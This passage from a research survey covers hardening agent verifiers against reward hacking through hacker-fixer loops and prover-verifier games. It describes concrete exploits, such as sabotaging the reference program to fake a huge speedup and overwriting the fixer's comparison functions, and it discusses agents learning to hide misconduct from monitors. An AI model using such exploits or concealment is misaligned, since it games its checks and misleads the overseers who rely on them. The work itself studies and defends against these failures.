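1. A hacker, which can read the verifier's code, tries to pass without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the verifier to block the attack.
3. A solver does the task honestly, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver still passes.

The hacker then attacks the new version. It sometimes found attacks that are very hard to guess without seeing the verifier's code. KernelBench tasks require programs that run faster than a reference program, and the verifier calculates the speedup by dividing the reference's running time by the submission's. In one attack, the hacker's submission found the reference program in memory and gave it extra work, so the verifier reported a 93,862-fold speedup. None of 49 attempts made without access to the verifier's code found this attack.

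On KernelBench, the loop cut the success rate of publicly known attacks from 62% to 0%, but the final verifier also rejected every honest submission from the two models tested. The KernelBench runs had replaced the solver with a single fixed solution that never used the standard method of submitting custom code, and the fixer blocked that method. Loosening two of the defences raised acceptance of honest submissions to 98% for one model and 92% for the other, and the known attacks still failed.

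On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, which are more varied, known attacks still succeeded 39% of the time, down from 50%, and attacks the model devised itself succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. Some tasks can't be repaired. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, and the verifier can't distinguish this from ordinary deletion.

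The October follow-up by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, starts by moving the verifier into a separate sandbox and copying in only the files it needs, which prevents tampering. The hacker-fixer loop then runs for up to 15 rounds. Two relatively weak models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, harden the verifier, and stronger models test it. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when it was told to cheat. The last column compares its success on honest attempts before and after hardening.

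| Tasks | Attacks that succeed before hardening, code hidden | After hardening, code hidden | After hardening, code visible | Honest attempts accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 69.9% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 93.1%, 91.2% |
| KernelBench | 93.1% | 0% | 81.1% | 98.7%, 98.1% |
| SETA | 90.1% | 35.1% | 74.2% | 95.3%, 90.3% |

Hardening worked well against an attacker that could not read the verifier, but poorly against one that could. It mostly removed flaws that an attacker might find without reading the verifier. These rates measure what Opus 5 can do when told to cheat, not how often it would cheat unprompted.

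Alternating between attacks and fixes helped more than fixing many attacks at once. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on the original verifier and patched it against all of them together, using the same checks on honest solutions. When Opus 5 could read the code, it defeated that version in 83.3% of attempts, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. On one programming task, the fixer added its own tests, and the hacker disabled the comparison function they relied on. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the next attack overwrote that one too. Both attacks targeted the fixer's additions, so attacking only the original verifier could not have revealed them.

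The loop has diminishing returns. With the code visible, the attack rate on Terminal Bench fell from 96.1% after the move to a sandbox to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15. If someone plans to train a model against the verifier, Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure can help decide which flaws to fix first, but only among flaws the auditor already knows about.

### Audits built into training

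Prover-verifier games take this further by training the verifier and its attacker together. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a powerful but untrusted prover has to convince a weaker verifier by answering its questions. Such a proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one, except with small probability.

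Several rounds of questions can make a false claim very unlikely to survive. If it survives each round with probability at most u, it survives T rounds with probability at most uᵀ. When u is one half, the claim has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving ten rounds. But if the claim lies in the verifier's blind spot, u is 1 and further questions don't help. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that the guarantees don't automatically hold when the verifier is a language model with fixed weights. Its strong results came in physics and chemistry, where the verifier knew enough to keep raising objections.

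Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, first proposed training models this way and tested it on toy problems. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied it to school mathematics at OpenAI. In each round, they trained a small verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then trained a larger model to play two roles, a helpful one rewarded for solutions that were right and convincing, and a sneaky one rewarded for solutions that were wrong and convincing. The next verifier trained on examples from all the earlier rounds, including the wrong solutions that had fooled earlier verifiers.

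The verifiers became harder to fool. Newly trained attackers could still fool a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round of retraining. After the initial round, they found no way to fool one a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. The sneaky solutions also became subtler. In a pilot with some design flaws, people given 45 seconds per solution became worse at spotting the errors in them, but better at judging the helpful solutions.

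Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. They suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, though they can't rule out poor training settings. This is a concern for research agents, which often use a copy of themselves as reviewer.

Training a model to give checkable answers also made it less accurate. A model trained only to be right solved about 80% of the problems, while one trained to be checkable as well solved about 60%. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided this loss by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the same answer. In tests on small, old models, the pair got 56.9% of problems right, almost the same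 as the solver alone, while the older method got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) study verifiers that learn to question a prover over several exchanges, which is closer to how an auditor works. The main obstacle to applying all these methods to research claims is that nobody has an answer key for new research. Kirchner and colleagues needed to know which solutions were wrong to reward the sneaky role and train the verifier. Planted errors could supply an answer key, and a sneaky model could write them. Because the model would keep looking for errors that the current auditor misses, its errors should also give a better estimate of what an adapting agent can get past the auditor.

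*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes methods that limit false acceptances for every possible prover from those that limit the average error over a set of tasks. Only the first kind protects against an agent that searches for the verifier's errors, because such an agent will soon find tasks where the verifier errs more often than average. Kirchner and colleagues prove that their game gives the first kind of guarantee, but their proof assumes perfect play and provers without the limits of real models. In practice, they could show only that the particular attacks they tried became harder.

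### When the auditor becomes another verifier

The main objection to adversarial auditing is that if an auditor's verdicts feed back into training, the agent can learn to exploit the auditor too. Training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal its misconduct instead of stopping it. In the inspection game, concealment lowers d. With L at four times g, auditing 31% of claims was just enough to deter exploitation when d was 65%. If the agent learns to hide some exploits and d falls to 40%, exploitation becomes worthwhile again unless auditors check at least half of all claims. Auditors may not notice the change, because detections would also fall if the agent were exploiting less.

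Attack-and-repair loops avoid part of this problem because they use the hacker's findings to repair the verifier and never show them to the agent. But an agent later trained against the repaired verifier can earn rewards by exploiting any remaining flaw. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained an agent this way, so nobody knows how long their repairs would keep working.

One reply is to keep the audit secret. Hiding the hardened verifiers' code cut Opus 5's success on Terminal Bench to about a fifth and stopped its attacks on KernelBench altogether. But outsiders can't inspect a secret check for mistakes, and an honest researcher whose claim fails can't tell whether the check was fair. Secrecy is also easy to lose. Zeng and colleagues plan to release their hardened verifiers, which will let others use and improve them but will also let future agents read them.

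Another response is to keep running new audits, changing the attacks, planted errors or auditors before an agent can learn them. Each audit takes computing time and expert attention, and when it leads to a repair, the stricter verifier rejects some honest work. A new audit also has to differ enough from earlier ones to find something new. Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same generation as the agent will think of much the same attacks. This is plausible for attacks that models invent, but the attacks people had devised for Terminal Bench still worked 39% of the time after hardening.

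The remaining reply is to keep some audits out of training, as a held-out check on the agent's honesty. The organiser uses the results to decide whether to trust the agent's claims, but never to reward or penalise the agent. This keeps training from distorting the estimate of the agent's honesty, but it also means these audits can't deter the agent from exploiting the verifier.

Audit results can also influence the agent through its developers. If developers train 16 versions of an agent without using audit verdicts, then deploy the one with the cleanest audit, they can be up to 16 times as likely to choose an agent that only looked clean as they would be with a single version. An organiser could use most audits for feedback and reserve a random sample whose results never reach the agent or anyone who tunes it. The reserved audits could reveal a rise in undetected cheating, but once developers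 study those cases to find the cause and retrain the agent, they need a new sample.
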